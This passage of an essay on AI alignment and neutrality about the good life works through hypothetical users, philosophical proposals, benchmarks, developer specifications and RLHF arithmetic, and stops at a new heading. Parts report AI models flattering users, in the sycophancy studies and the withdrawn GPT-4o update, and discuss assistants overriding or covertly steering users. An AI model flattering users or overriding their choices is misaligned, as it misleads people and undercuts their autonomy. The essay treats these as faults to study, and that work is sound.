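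Tasioulas's own view also gives Ana some protection. Like Raz, he thinks several options can be good without any being best. In those cases, he sees good reason to leave the choice to people rather than an automated system, because they develop their tastes and characters by making it.

### Gabriel's search for principles that people can share

Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed. He looks instead for fair ways to choose principles, and takes three from theories of the state.

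The first is overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which people have defended from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights against being harmed have the widest support, but they don't settle most of what an assistant should do. Rights to goods such as education give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, who compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, Africa and South America were poorly represented, and the meanings of the terms varied between documents. Still, the five shared principles do not include an ideal of the good life.

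The second is the veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks that people who didn't know their own beliefs or position would want AI to be safe. He suggests more tentatively that they would want humans to keep control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead, and that they might want AI to benefit the worst-off. Someone who could turn out to be either Ana or an ambitious colleague would have reason to refuse an assistant that always favored one of their lives. The perfectionist's objection to Rawls's veil applies here too.

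The third method, social choice, is to add up people's views or put principles to a vote. Adding up views is difficult because preferences can be inconsistent and because theorems, starting with Kenneth Arrow's, show that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet even a few mild conditions at once. Voting can give principles legitimacy that good arguments alone can't. But if 60% of voters thought that clerks should aim higher, a vote could commit Ana's assistant to telling her so. Contented minorities are safer under the other two methods, unless the voters first agree to leave such questions alone.

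Getting the principles right would not settle who may choose them. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. He finds many of its rulings reasonable and its procedures good, but thinks it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, in which a power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe it is rightful. By that definition, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises should make the rules, explain them in familiar terms and let people challenge them.

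This matters for companies that adopt neutral principles on their own initiative. Rozenshtein (2026), who works at Anthropic, describes the constitution for its model Claude as "recognizably Rawlsian political liberalism" in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, but Anthropic wrote that constitution. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or the public should decide alone, and suggest combining the two approaches.

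### Choosing a rule for an AI from behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues tested how real people choose. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four for a bonus of up to £1.50. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI could help with the harvest.

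The participant chose whether the AI's rule was to help the players who were worst off or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. The researchers randomly assigned people to choose either before learning which field they had (behind the veil) or after. Later, they gave each person a new field and asked them to choose again. The table compares people behind the veil with people who knew their field.

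| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice against one's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with an avatar | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
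| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The large studies give more reliable figures, since the range of uncertainty in the first study runs from 2.7 to 37.6. In the second study, some people chose to help the worst-off and then received a field that gave them a selfish reason to switch. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. The veil didn't have this effect on people who had chosen to maximise the harvest.

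In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for at most 2.5%. The 51% figure may exaggerate the role of fairness, because the researchers asked for reasons after people had chosen, and someone who has just helped the worst-off has an obvious motive to mention fairness.

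These results support using a veil to decide who gets an AI's help. They provide very little evidence about ideals of the good, because everyone in the game wanted the same thing. Nobody had to decide whether the AI should encourage a player who would rather rest. The researchers could hide people's fields by assigning them later, but they couldn't make people forget their values, which Rawls's veil also hides. A closer test would ask people to choose a rule for an assistant that will serve a randomly selected stranger, who may be contented or ambitious. The rules would need careful wording, because the veil had no clear effect in the fifth study, where the rules had no descriptions, and people might choose a rule called "help people flourish" just for its name.

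### Utility, professional or friend

Gabriel expects people behind the veil of ignorance to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that runs public services. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also allows principles to vary with the practice and with local customs. So how far an assistant may steer Ana could depend on the role it plays for her.

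| Role | Why people accept it | What it may do about the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Public utility | Everyone relies on it, whatever they value | Write the note, and set out the case for each choice if Ana asks |
| Professional | Ana has asked for help with a particular matter | Also point out, once, that declining "for good" may end future offers |
| Friend | Each has chosen the other, and each can answer back | Also tell her openly, and more than once, that she is making a mistake |

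None of the three may steer her secretly. The utility has the least freedom because people who disagree about how to live all depend on it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) similarly defends neutrality on political questions as a way to keep the trust of opposing sides. It concludes that society needs some widely trusted, neutral AI systems, though not every system has to be neutral. It also calls for presenting the strongest arguments on each side. If Ana asked whether to take the job, she should hear the best case for managing and the best case for keeping her evenings.

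Doctors and teachers hold views about how to live, but their roles limit how far they may urge those views on others. A doctor may press a patient to stop smoking, because the patient came about his health and the evidence is good, but should not tell him to seek a promotion. Teachers have more latitude with children, who are still learning to choose, and parents and inspectors can find out what they teach.

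Friends have the most latitude to interfere, and an AI companion has the weakest claim to it. A friendly manner shouldn't be enough to give it that latitude. Ana's sister knows her, has to live with the consequences of a quarrel and might change her own mind. A companion app has the same conversation with many people, and its maker may earn more the longer they talk. The trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that a warm manner can make people want AI companionship more without clearly benefiting them.

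The same assistant may draft Ana's note, check her pension and keep her company in one day, so its maker can't give it a single fixed role. A sensible default is the restraint of a utility, which Ana can relax by asking for an opinion or an argument.

### Steering that a person has asked for

A user could also ask an assistant to push her towards a goal. Suppose Ana wants to learn Italian and tells the assistant to pester her each evening until she has practised. She chose the goal, and developers who offered the same service for any lawful goal would not be ranking learning Italian above watching television. *Positive Alignment* asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. When users choose the goals an assistant pushes them towards, each person defines flourishing for themselves.

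Carl might ask the assistant to argue with him whenever he opens the videos after eleven, then tell it at one in the morning to be quiet. If the assistant obeys immediately, it is useless to him, but if it refuses, it overrules him. He can avoid this problem by setting a rule for cancelling in the afternoon, for instance that a cancellation takes effect at noon the next day. He has then agreed to the delay as well as the arguing, and he can still watch the videos if he puts up with the argument.

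Such consent covers only what the person asked for. Permission to nag Ana about Italian doesn't extend to her career. A request like "Help me live better" is so vague that the assistant would have to fill in the details from the developer's ideal. And if the assistant had been praising ambition for a month before Ana agreed to career coaching, it would be partly responsible for her agreement.

A default setting can leave people using a feature they never consented to. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant offers career coaching to 100 people. Only 5 turn it on when it is off by default, but 80 keep it when it is on by default. At least 75 of those 80 have coaching only because of the default, so the company can't cite their use of it as proof of consent.

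Developers have to choose some default, and leaving coaching off also has an effect, since it leaves people's habits as they are. But the 75 users who never change the setting haven't asked anyone to change their lives, which is a good reason to leave coaching off. A developer could also ask everyone during set-up whether they want coaching. The wording would still matter, because a menu that starts with "career growth" suggests a goal, while "Is there anything you'd like me to push you on?" lets Ana answer "Italian" or "no".

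## What alignment proposals and developers say about a user's long-term good

Many people will skip a question about what they'd like an assistant to push them on, but the assistant still has to decide how to treat them. A more powerful system that plans for people it has never consulted faces the same problem. Researchers have proposed several ways to serve people's long-term good in such cases, and AI companies have written instructions about it for their models. The most ambitious proposal, also one of the earliest, would have a superintelligent AI work out what people would want if they were wiser.

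### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Handing Fred the empty box wouldn't really help him.

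Yudkowsky wanted the AI to account for more than missing facts. It would estimate what humanity would want with more knowledge, quicker minds and more time to mature together, and if we "were more the people we wished we were". To explain that last condition, he imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but he actually hates Steve, and he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If the hatred faded, Fred would be horrified by what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

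The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among the things people would want. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would act on what it found, which could include replacing the whole scheme with one people would like better.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

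- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Someone who won't want a banana if they get one, and will complain if they don't, is muddled.

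An AI might predict that after twenty more years of thought, Ana would wish she had taken the promotion. That would be a medium-distance wish at best. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful human should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". An assistant that followed this rule would write Ana's note.

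Yudkowsky didn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that warns Fred about a fatal wish and then grants it because Fred insists has done something close to murder. So he would let a very powerful AI look further ahead, but with a bias towards caution. Our wiser future selves should be able to stop something much more easily than they can make something happen. He imagines an 80% chance that our selves, extrapolated unimaginably far, would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand now. That might justify preventing people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it wouldn't justify filling their lives with it. By the same reasoning, a planner that expected Ana's distant self to prize ambition should preserve managers' jobs but not interfere with how she spends her evenings.

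Yudkowsky also thought that humanity's extrapolated wishes should set a few universal background rules and not "optimize every detail of individual lives", which would protect Ana well. But by the end of the essay he had concluded that safeguards like these mostly belong to a world people might choose to live in, and that programmers shouldn't fix them in the AI's starting instructions. Ana would then be protected only if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to include such safeguards.

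He chose not to simply give each person their own extrapolated wish because an infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might never include growing into an adult human. He suspected that most people would want to intervene anyway. This resembles Kraut's case of the child who has known only cake. The argument is good for infants, but the starting design relies on the majority's extrapolated wishes to distinguish an infant from a contented adult.

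Carl is muddled in almost exactly the way the banana example describes. When he has the videos, he wishes he could stop watching, and if they disappeared, he would probably want them back. The clause about the people we wish we were would give extra weight to his wish to be someone who stops. This extrapolation is short-distance because he already expresses that wish on some nights.

### Which idealised Ana?

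The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, later a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, raised a serious difficulty for such views in a 2021 essay on idealised values. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they can give different answers. Nothing seems to make one way correct unless the person's existing attitudes favour it.

For instance, we could improve Ana's knowledge by having her read the memoirs of a hundred managers, or by giving her ten years with more free time in the evenings and better friends. Both versions of Ana would know more than she does today, but they might disagree about the promotion. Even the same memoirs could lead her to different conclusions if she read them in a different order.

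Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wanted the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, so that their own attitudes would determine the method. But Ana has probably never thought about methods of extrapolation, and a wiser Ana could choose one only if the AI already had a method for making her wiser. Yudkowsky hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to much the same result. If they didn't, he would accept any satisfactory endpoint that left people with a nice place to live. That may be sensible for humanity's future, but an adviser can't use it to decide which of two idealised Anas to believe.

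Someone's ideals can also enter through the choice of method. Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to include the ways people influence one another, but he suggested that the AI might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing "trash-talk TV show". Most people would agree about the worst shows, but someone still has to decide which influences make people better, and Ana might disagree with that person about some of her favourite programmes.

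Carlsmith's objection has little force when extrapolation only corrects a factual mistake, because almost any way of informing Fred leads him to choose box B. The objection becomes stronger as extrapolation moves from facts to what kind of life someone would want. Extrapolated volition is therefore a good reason to tell Ana about something she has overlooked, but not to overrule her.

### The standards of a good assistant

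Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences, actual or idealised, as the target of alignment. Part of their case concerns how AI systems infer preferences from behaviour. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to e^(β*U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is how much the person values the expected result and β is how reliably they choose what they value.

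Suppose Carl opens the video app on 28 nights out of 30. With β set to 1, the model infers that he values watching over stopping by ln(28/2), or about 2.6 units. With β at 0.5, which allows for more mistakes, the figure doubles to 5.3. For any positive β, whatever he does most often is what he values most in the model, so it can't represent a man who wants to stop and usually fails.

Researchers have tried to fix this by having a system learn people's biases along with their preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits the absurd theory that people are trying to get what they want least. They recommend richer models, in which people have limited time and attention and build their preferences out of reasons and values. Such models could also leave two options unranked, and Raz thought many choices between careers were of this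 kind.

Their larger proposal is to align each AI system with the standards that suit its role. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate these standards.

This would change how developers collect judgements about Ana's note. Labellers usually say which of two drafts they prefer overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this confuses overall preferences with judgements about a particular norm. A developer could instead ask which draft does what the user requested. A labeller who thinks Ana should take the promotion could still see that the hopeful last line isn't part of her request.

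People who disagree about how to live can often agree about what a job requires. A solicitor will draft a will she considers foolish, and her clients would be shocked if she quietly changed it to what she thought was better. For a task as definite as Ana's note, the requirements of the job seem a better basis for agreement than any theory of wellbeing.

A general assistant's job is less clearly defined than that of a video search tool, which should find Carl the videos he asks for. If Carl has told the assistant he wishes he could stop watching them, some people would expect a good assistant to mention it, and others would think it none of the assistant's business. Having everyone affected negotiate what the assistant should do might not settle the dispute. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want that negotiation to proceed by agreement rather than by adding up preferences, so that a contented minority's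 objection to nagging wouldn't simply be outweighed.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Experiments have produced evidence that people's ratings of an AI are a poor guide to whether it helps them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI.

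In one study, people who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right, as some presumably were, and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would therefore teach it to flatter. The study measured intentions right after a conversation, so it doesn't show how many friendships suffered.

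A similar problem appeared in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter people. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Evidence about longer use is harder to interpret. In another 2025 trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and more distant AI versions is better evidence on this point, because they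 assigned the versions at random.

These results are evidence against using Ana's approval to judge whether an assistant has treated her well, but not against her preference for quiet evenings, which she formed over years of having them. Carl's case is more like the experiments because he also keeps returning to something that may not be doing him much good.

### Flourishing as a technical target

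*Positive Alignment* cites this gap between preference and wellbeing as one reason to give AI systems a more demanding aim. It compares alignment research with psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying illness and only later turned to what makes lives go well. A model can satisfy every safety rule and still flatter or distract people. Developers could address each fault separately, but the paper proposes training models to promote human flourishing, in the hope that fewer of these faults would arise.

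Under this definition, a positively aligned system stays safe and cooperative, and it actively supports flourishing in a way that is pluralistic, suited to the context, subject to many centres of control and "user-authored". The last condition protects Ana because it lets users and communities decide which goals a system pursues for them. Some people could choose a system that only follows instructions, while others could choose one that holds them to long-term goals. *Positive Alignment* calls this "consented guidance" and contrasts it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

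The proposal also warns that a system meant to support flourishing may contain hidden beliefs about what is good, push people towards a narrow set of values and justify this as kindness. It leaves open when, if ever, an AI may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, it doesn't assume that people's ideas of flourishing would eventually converge. This avoids the choice between idealised versions of Ana, but means that somebody has to choose when values conflict.

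Much of the proposed technical work would happen before anyone uses the model. Developers would add more text that shows people treating one another well, and would build filters that can tell politeness from "genuine moral depth". They would also train reward models to represent conflicts between values, such as autonomy and guidance. Ana can't make any of these decisions, but she can choose among the finished models, and *Positive Alignment* recommends a wide variety of them, adapted by many different institutions. That variety helps her only if somebody offers a model that doesn't treat a quiet life as a failure to develop.

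The proposed measures raise the same issue. Under one, an assistant succeeds if it helps a user finish a task and learn to do it alone next time. That suits Carl if he wants to manage his own evenings, but if Ana asked for a note, she would get a lesson in writing notes. Another measure tracks whether a user moves from impulsive to reflective desires. Someone would first have to decide whether Ana's desire for an evening of television is impulsive or reflective.

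Memory is a harder problem. *Positive Alignment* describes systems that remember a user's long-term projects and give them priority over impulsive requests. Suppose Carl tells his assistant at one in the morning that he wishes he could stop watching videos, and three weeks later it brings this up when he asks for new channels. The proposal is to resist short-term preferences that conflict with goals the user has *stated*, and Carl's late-night remark may not be a statement of a goal. The assistant could ask him the next afternoon whether he wants it to remember what he said, and if he says yes, the goal really is his.

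### Scoring models on seven dimensions

Training AI for flourishing requires a way to measure it. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations. The benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

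About 70% of the questions have fixed answers, many of them from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. The rest are open questions like those people ask when they want advice. An AI judge plays an expert, such as a financial professional, and answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it is actionable. These answers are weighted and added up to give a raw total between −103 and 32.5. Negative totals become 0, and the rest are scaled proportionally so that 32.5 becomes 100. A response that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points from its raw total, which always brings its final score to 0.

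Judges for the other dimensions also score a response if they consider it relevant. For example, if someone asks how to invest for retirement and the model suggests talking it over with family, the relationships judge also scores the response. Each dimension has three component scores, for its fixed-answer questions, its own open questions and relevant responses to other dimensions' questions.

The benchmark combines these three scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 74, 43 and 25 on the components of faith, which gives a geometric mean of 43, compared with an ordinary average of 47. The benchmark then combines the seven dimension scores the same way. A model with 90 on six dimensions and 30 on the seventh gets about 77, rather than the ordinary average of 81, so its high scores make up less for the low one.

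That formula is reasonable for scoring a model but would be a bad way to score a person's life. Hilliard and colleagues don't propose scoring users, but a developer might borrow the formula to train an assistant. A user named Ana, for example, might get 90 on six dimensions but 30 on faith because she isn't religious.

| Change | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 81.4 |
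| Health rises from 90 to 100 | 78.1 | 82.9 |
| Faith rises from 30 to 40 | 80.2 | 82.9 |

Under the geometric mean, the assistant would push everyone towards whatever they cared about least. For example, it would gain more than twice as much by making Ana slightly more religious as by making her healthier.

Much of the benchmark's idea of flourishing suits Ana. Its definition of happiness includes satisfaction with life as a whole, and its definition of good relationships includes being content with them. Its faith dimension suits her less well. Most of the dimensions come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. He regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components, but Hilliard and colleagues made faith a separate dimension, partly because of research on churchgoers.

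The rules on deferring to the user matter more for Ana. A response that is useless because it defers or doesn't answer gets the lowest score, as a harmful one does. That makes sense for a question about a medicine. But if two careers are incommensurable, an adviser may have good reason to set out the considerations and leave the choice to Ana, and a judge might mistake that for a failure to answer.

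In 2025 o3 came top of 28 models with 72, well short of the target of 90. In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), which covers tests of 36 models in June, the leaders scored 83 or 84. Gloo also ran a second version of the test, which Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *The Flourishing AI Benchmark*, designed to judge models by a Christian understanding of flourishing. The best score on that version was 78. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* page still listed the June results as its latest in late November. The average scores were:

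| Dimension | General version | Christian version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Character | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Health | 81 | 75 | 6 |

Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower on the Christian version. The gap was smallest for health, where people of different faiths mostly want the same things, and largest for faith. One model's Christian score fell between December and June mainly because its answers had become more pluralistic. Answers that survey many traditions may well disappoint a Christian who wants Christian advice. But if a developer trained a general assistant to score well on this version, it would give Christian advice to people who hadn't asked for it.

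Gloo attributes the lower scores to developers designing models to be neutral, but says in the same report that current models "are not neutral on questions of values". In Rawls's terms, a model can be neutral in aim, because nobody built it to favour secular lives, and still give answers that suit secular users better.

Changes in the scores over time are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 fell from 83 to 79 on the general version between December and June, while its accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83% to 37%. Under the formula published in 2025, the drop in accuracy alone would lower the overall score by about 3 points. The average faith score rose from 35 in the 2025 paper to 79 that December, an increase so large that it probably reflects changes in the test as well as in the models. Gloo warns that its AI judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, may change in ways it can't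 control.

The benchmark also scores single responses, so it can't detect an assistant that gradually makes Carl more dependent. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer test that checks conversations of several turns for both harmful and supportive behaviour. This test is closer to Carl's problem, but only a study of real users could show whether their lives went better.

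### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers use their own documents in training, so those documents probably affect users more than any of these proposals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its account of helpfulness covers what a user wants right now, the deeper aim behind the request and the unstated standards an answer should meet. It also covers autonomy, meaning the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and wellbeing, which means giving "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user".

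For Ana, nearly all of these lead to the same answer. She wants a friendly refusal, her deeper aim is to keep her evenings without annoying her manager, and the decision is plainly hers. Askell and colleagues say that Claude may voice a concern about a request but should then do as the user wishes, and that it should treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

The effect of the provision on flourishing is less certain. Askell and colleagues want Claude to serve people's long-term wellbeing without "imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals". Claude can instead draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, they say people generally see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and honesty, encouraging real connection and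 "supporting a person's growth" as signs of care.

Rawls, Raz and Nussbaum would agree on most of this. Growth could cause trouble for Ana, because a model might treat her refusal as a chance to help her grow, although she hasn't asked to. The warnings against paternalism count against that reading, but Anthropic deliberately relies on judgement more than on strict rules, so it doesn't specify exactly how to balance them against growth. Ana gets some further protection from a passage on pluralism, where Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and, where feasible, to act in ways that people from very different traditions could reasonably accept.

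The constitution is more specific about reliance, which it treats as acceptable when it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest. This rule suits Ana's note better than a measure that rewards teaching her to write it herself.

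The same distinction applies to Carl, though he depends on videos rather than on Claude. An assistant that reminds him he said he wanted to stop is using his standard, while one that infers a problem from his viewing alone is using its own. The constitution permits some such inferences, and lists enabling unhealthy patterns among the things people see as harmful. A cautious way to act on one would be to ask Carl about it and believe his answer.

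Askell and colleagues also want Claude to follow instructions from businesses that build products on it, even when the instructions are unusual, if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them and the potential for harm is low. So if Ana's employer provides her assistant, the firm could probably have it mention internal vacancies, and she might not be able to see that instruction. An instruction to wear down employees who refuse promotion should fail the test because that would be manipulation.

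Anthropic expects to revise *Claude's Constitution*. In late November 2026, the company was still describing it on its web page as the final authority on Claude's intended character and warning that training might not always achieve what the document describes.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first released in May 2024. According to *Positive Alignment*, it sets out how to settle conflicts between instructions from the platform, developers and users. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should consider a user's long-term goals. If a conversation seems to conflict with them, the assistant should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. It should help people without flattering them or always agreeing with them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on supporting users' connections with other people, which also covers users who see the assistant as a companion.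 *Positive Alignment* reports that a December 2025 update told models to love humanity, be curious and be warm.

The two companies' texts would usually lead to the same behaviour, but "long-term goals" and "long-term flourishing" are different standards. Ana's goals are her own, and declining the promotion serves them. Her flourishing might depend on a standard she doesn't share, which is why Anthropic needs its warning against imposing one. The wording about goals offers less to people who have never had a chance to form many. Bea's stated goal is another month like the last one, so an assistant that considered only conflicts with her goals would have no reason to mention the evening course.

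Neither text guarantees what a trained model will do. If part of the training rewards answers that users like, the model may learn the flattery that both companies reject in their documents. Developers can test for the narrower fault in Ana's case fairly easily, by asking the model for a thousand notes like hers and counting how many end with a hope that the post will come up again.

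## How the ideals of a few can enter an alignment target

Suppose a developer runs that test and finds the hopeful ending in 900 of the 1,000 notes. Probably nobody at the company decided that clerks should want to be managers. The pattern could have come from the people who wrote the model's specification, the people or AI models that judged its answers, the experts who created a benchmark, or whoever chose the training texts. Each of these groups is tiny compared with the number of people who will use the model.

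### Five routes

The people who write a specification have the most visible influence. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as a set of principles from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reproduces many of these principles. Under one, the model should prefer the response that most respects a list of rights, including the right to rest. Under two others, it should avoid offending people from non-Western traditions or from less industrialised, rich or capitalistic countries. So the constitution's writers had noticed the risk that their own ideals would dominate, but they still decided which traditions to mention.

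As Rozenshtein points out, the 2026 version of Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that Anthropic's appeals to constitutionalism and virtue may obscure who holds the power to shape the model and who is accountable for it. That seems a fair criticism of the word "constitution", because Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution alone, which a government usually can't do with its country's. Even so, outsiders can check a published specification more easily than anything else that goes into a model.

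**Raters** have influence wherever the specification doesn't determine which response is better. If two drafts of Ana's note both follow the rules, the rater picks the one they prefer. A company that hires raters for their careful written English may end up with people who enjoyed school and expect to do well in life, even if it never asks for their views on ambition.

Raters' tastes can also re-enter an alignment target through **AI judges**. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public survey, researchers built a judge and told it only to apply the Model Spec. They acknowledge that its earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. A judge can also exaggerate those preferences. If the raters it learned from preferred one draft 70% of the time, and it always picks the higher-scoring draft, it will pick that draft every time. Another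 developer who trains on its verdicts won't see that raters preferred the other draft 30% of the time.

**Benchmark rubrics** bring in the ideals of whoever writes them, as the faith dimension of Gloo's benchmark did. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that benchmarks both measure models and help shape what they appear to be. Johnson criticises the single "win rate" OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 because it hides differences between raters. If a model's win rate rises from 60% to 70%, its developer will count that as progress, even if the whole gain came from raters who prefer answers that urge people on.

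The choice of **training texts** is the hardest influence to trace. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) used Claude to label the values in 309,815 conversations, split evenly between three models and twenty languages. Claude's replies leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian, even after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Anthropic did not deliberately choose these differences and doesn't know what causes them, but it suspects that the amount and kind of text available in each language may play a part. In the company's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Ana might likewise get more support for her decision in one language than in another.

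The three models also differed. Opus 4.6 tended to stay within the scope of a request, while Opus 4.7 more often suggested next steps and pointed out risks users hadn't asked about. These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations, but they add up over millions of users.

### How a 70% taste becomes nearly everyone's answer

The usual training method can also turn a common opinion into an almost universal one. Suppose Ana asks the assistant what it thinks of her decision, and raters compare two replies. One supports her and the other urges her to aim higher. If 70% of the raters prefer the second, the formula for training a reward model gives it a score higher by

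ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores. The standard penalty for moving away from its starting point is a number, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have shifted. The best trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the ambitious reply by e^(0.85/β), or (7/3)^(1/β). When β is 0.1, the factor is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800.

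| β | Odds multiplied by | Ambitious replies after training, if 50% before | If 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 98.6% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.98% | 98% |

With β at 1, a model that initially gives the two replies equally often ends up split 70 to 30, like the raters. A lower β weakens the penalty, which lets training exaggerate the raters' preference. If only 55% of raters preferred the ambitious reply, such a model trained with β at 0.1 would give it 88% of the time.

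The calculation assumes only two possible replies, a reward model that reproduces the 70% exactly and keeps its scores on their original scale, and training that continues until it reaches the best trade-off. In practice, developers may rescale the scores or stop training early, and a model can write a reply that combines the two. The real effect could therefore be much smaller than 4,800, though it would usually still favour the majority.

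The deeper problem is that the formula treats the other 30% as mistaken. Freedman (2026) explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that reward models normally treat raters as noisy reporters of the same underlying value, who make more mistakes when two answers are close. If 30 raters in 100 misread a sum, the developer should go with the other 70. But if those 30 would side with Ana however often they were asked, they haven't made a mistake. The pooled data look the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell error from disagreement without recording who chose what.

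### Comparing models with the World Values Survey

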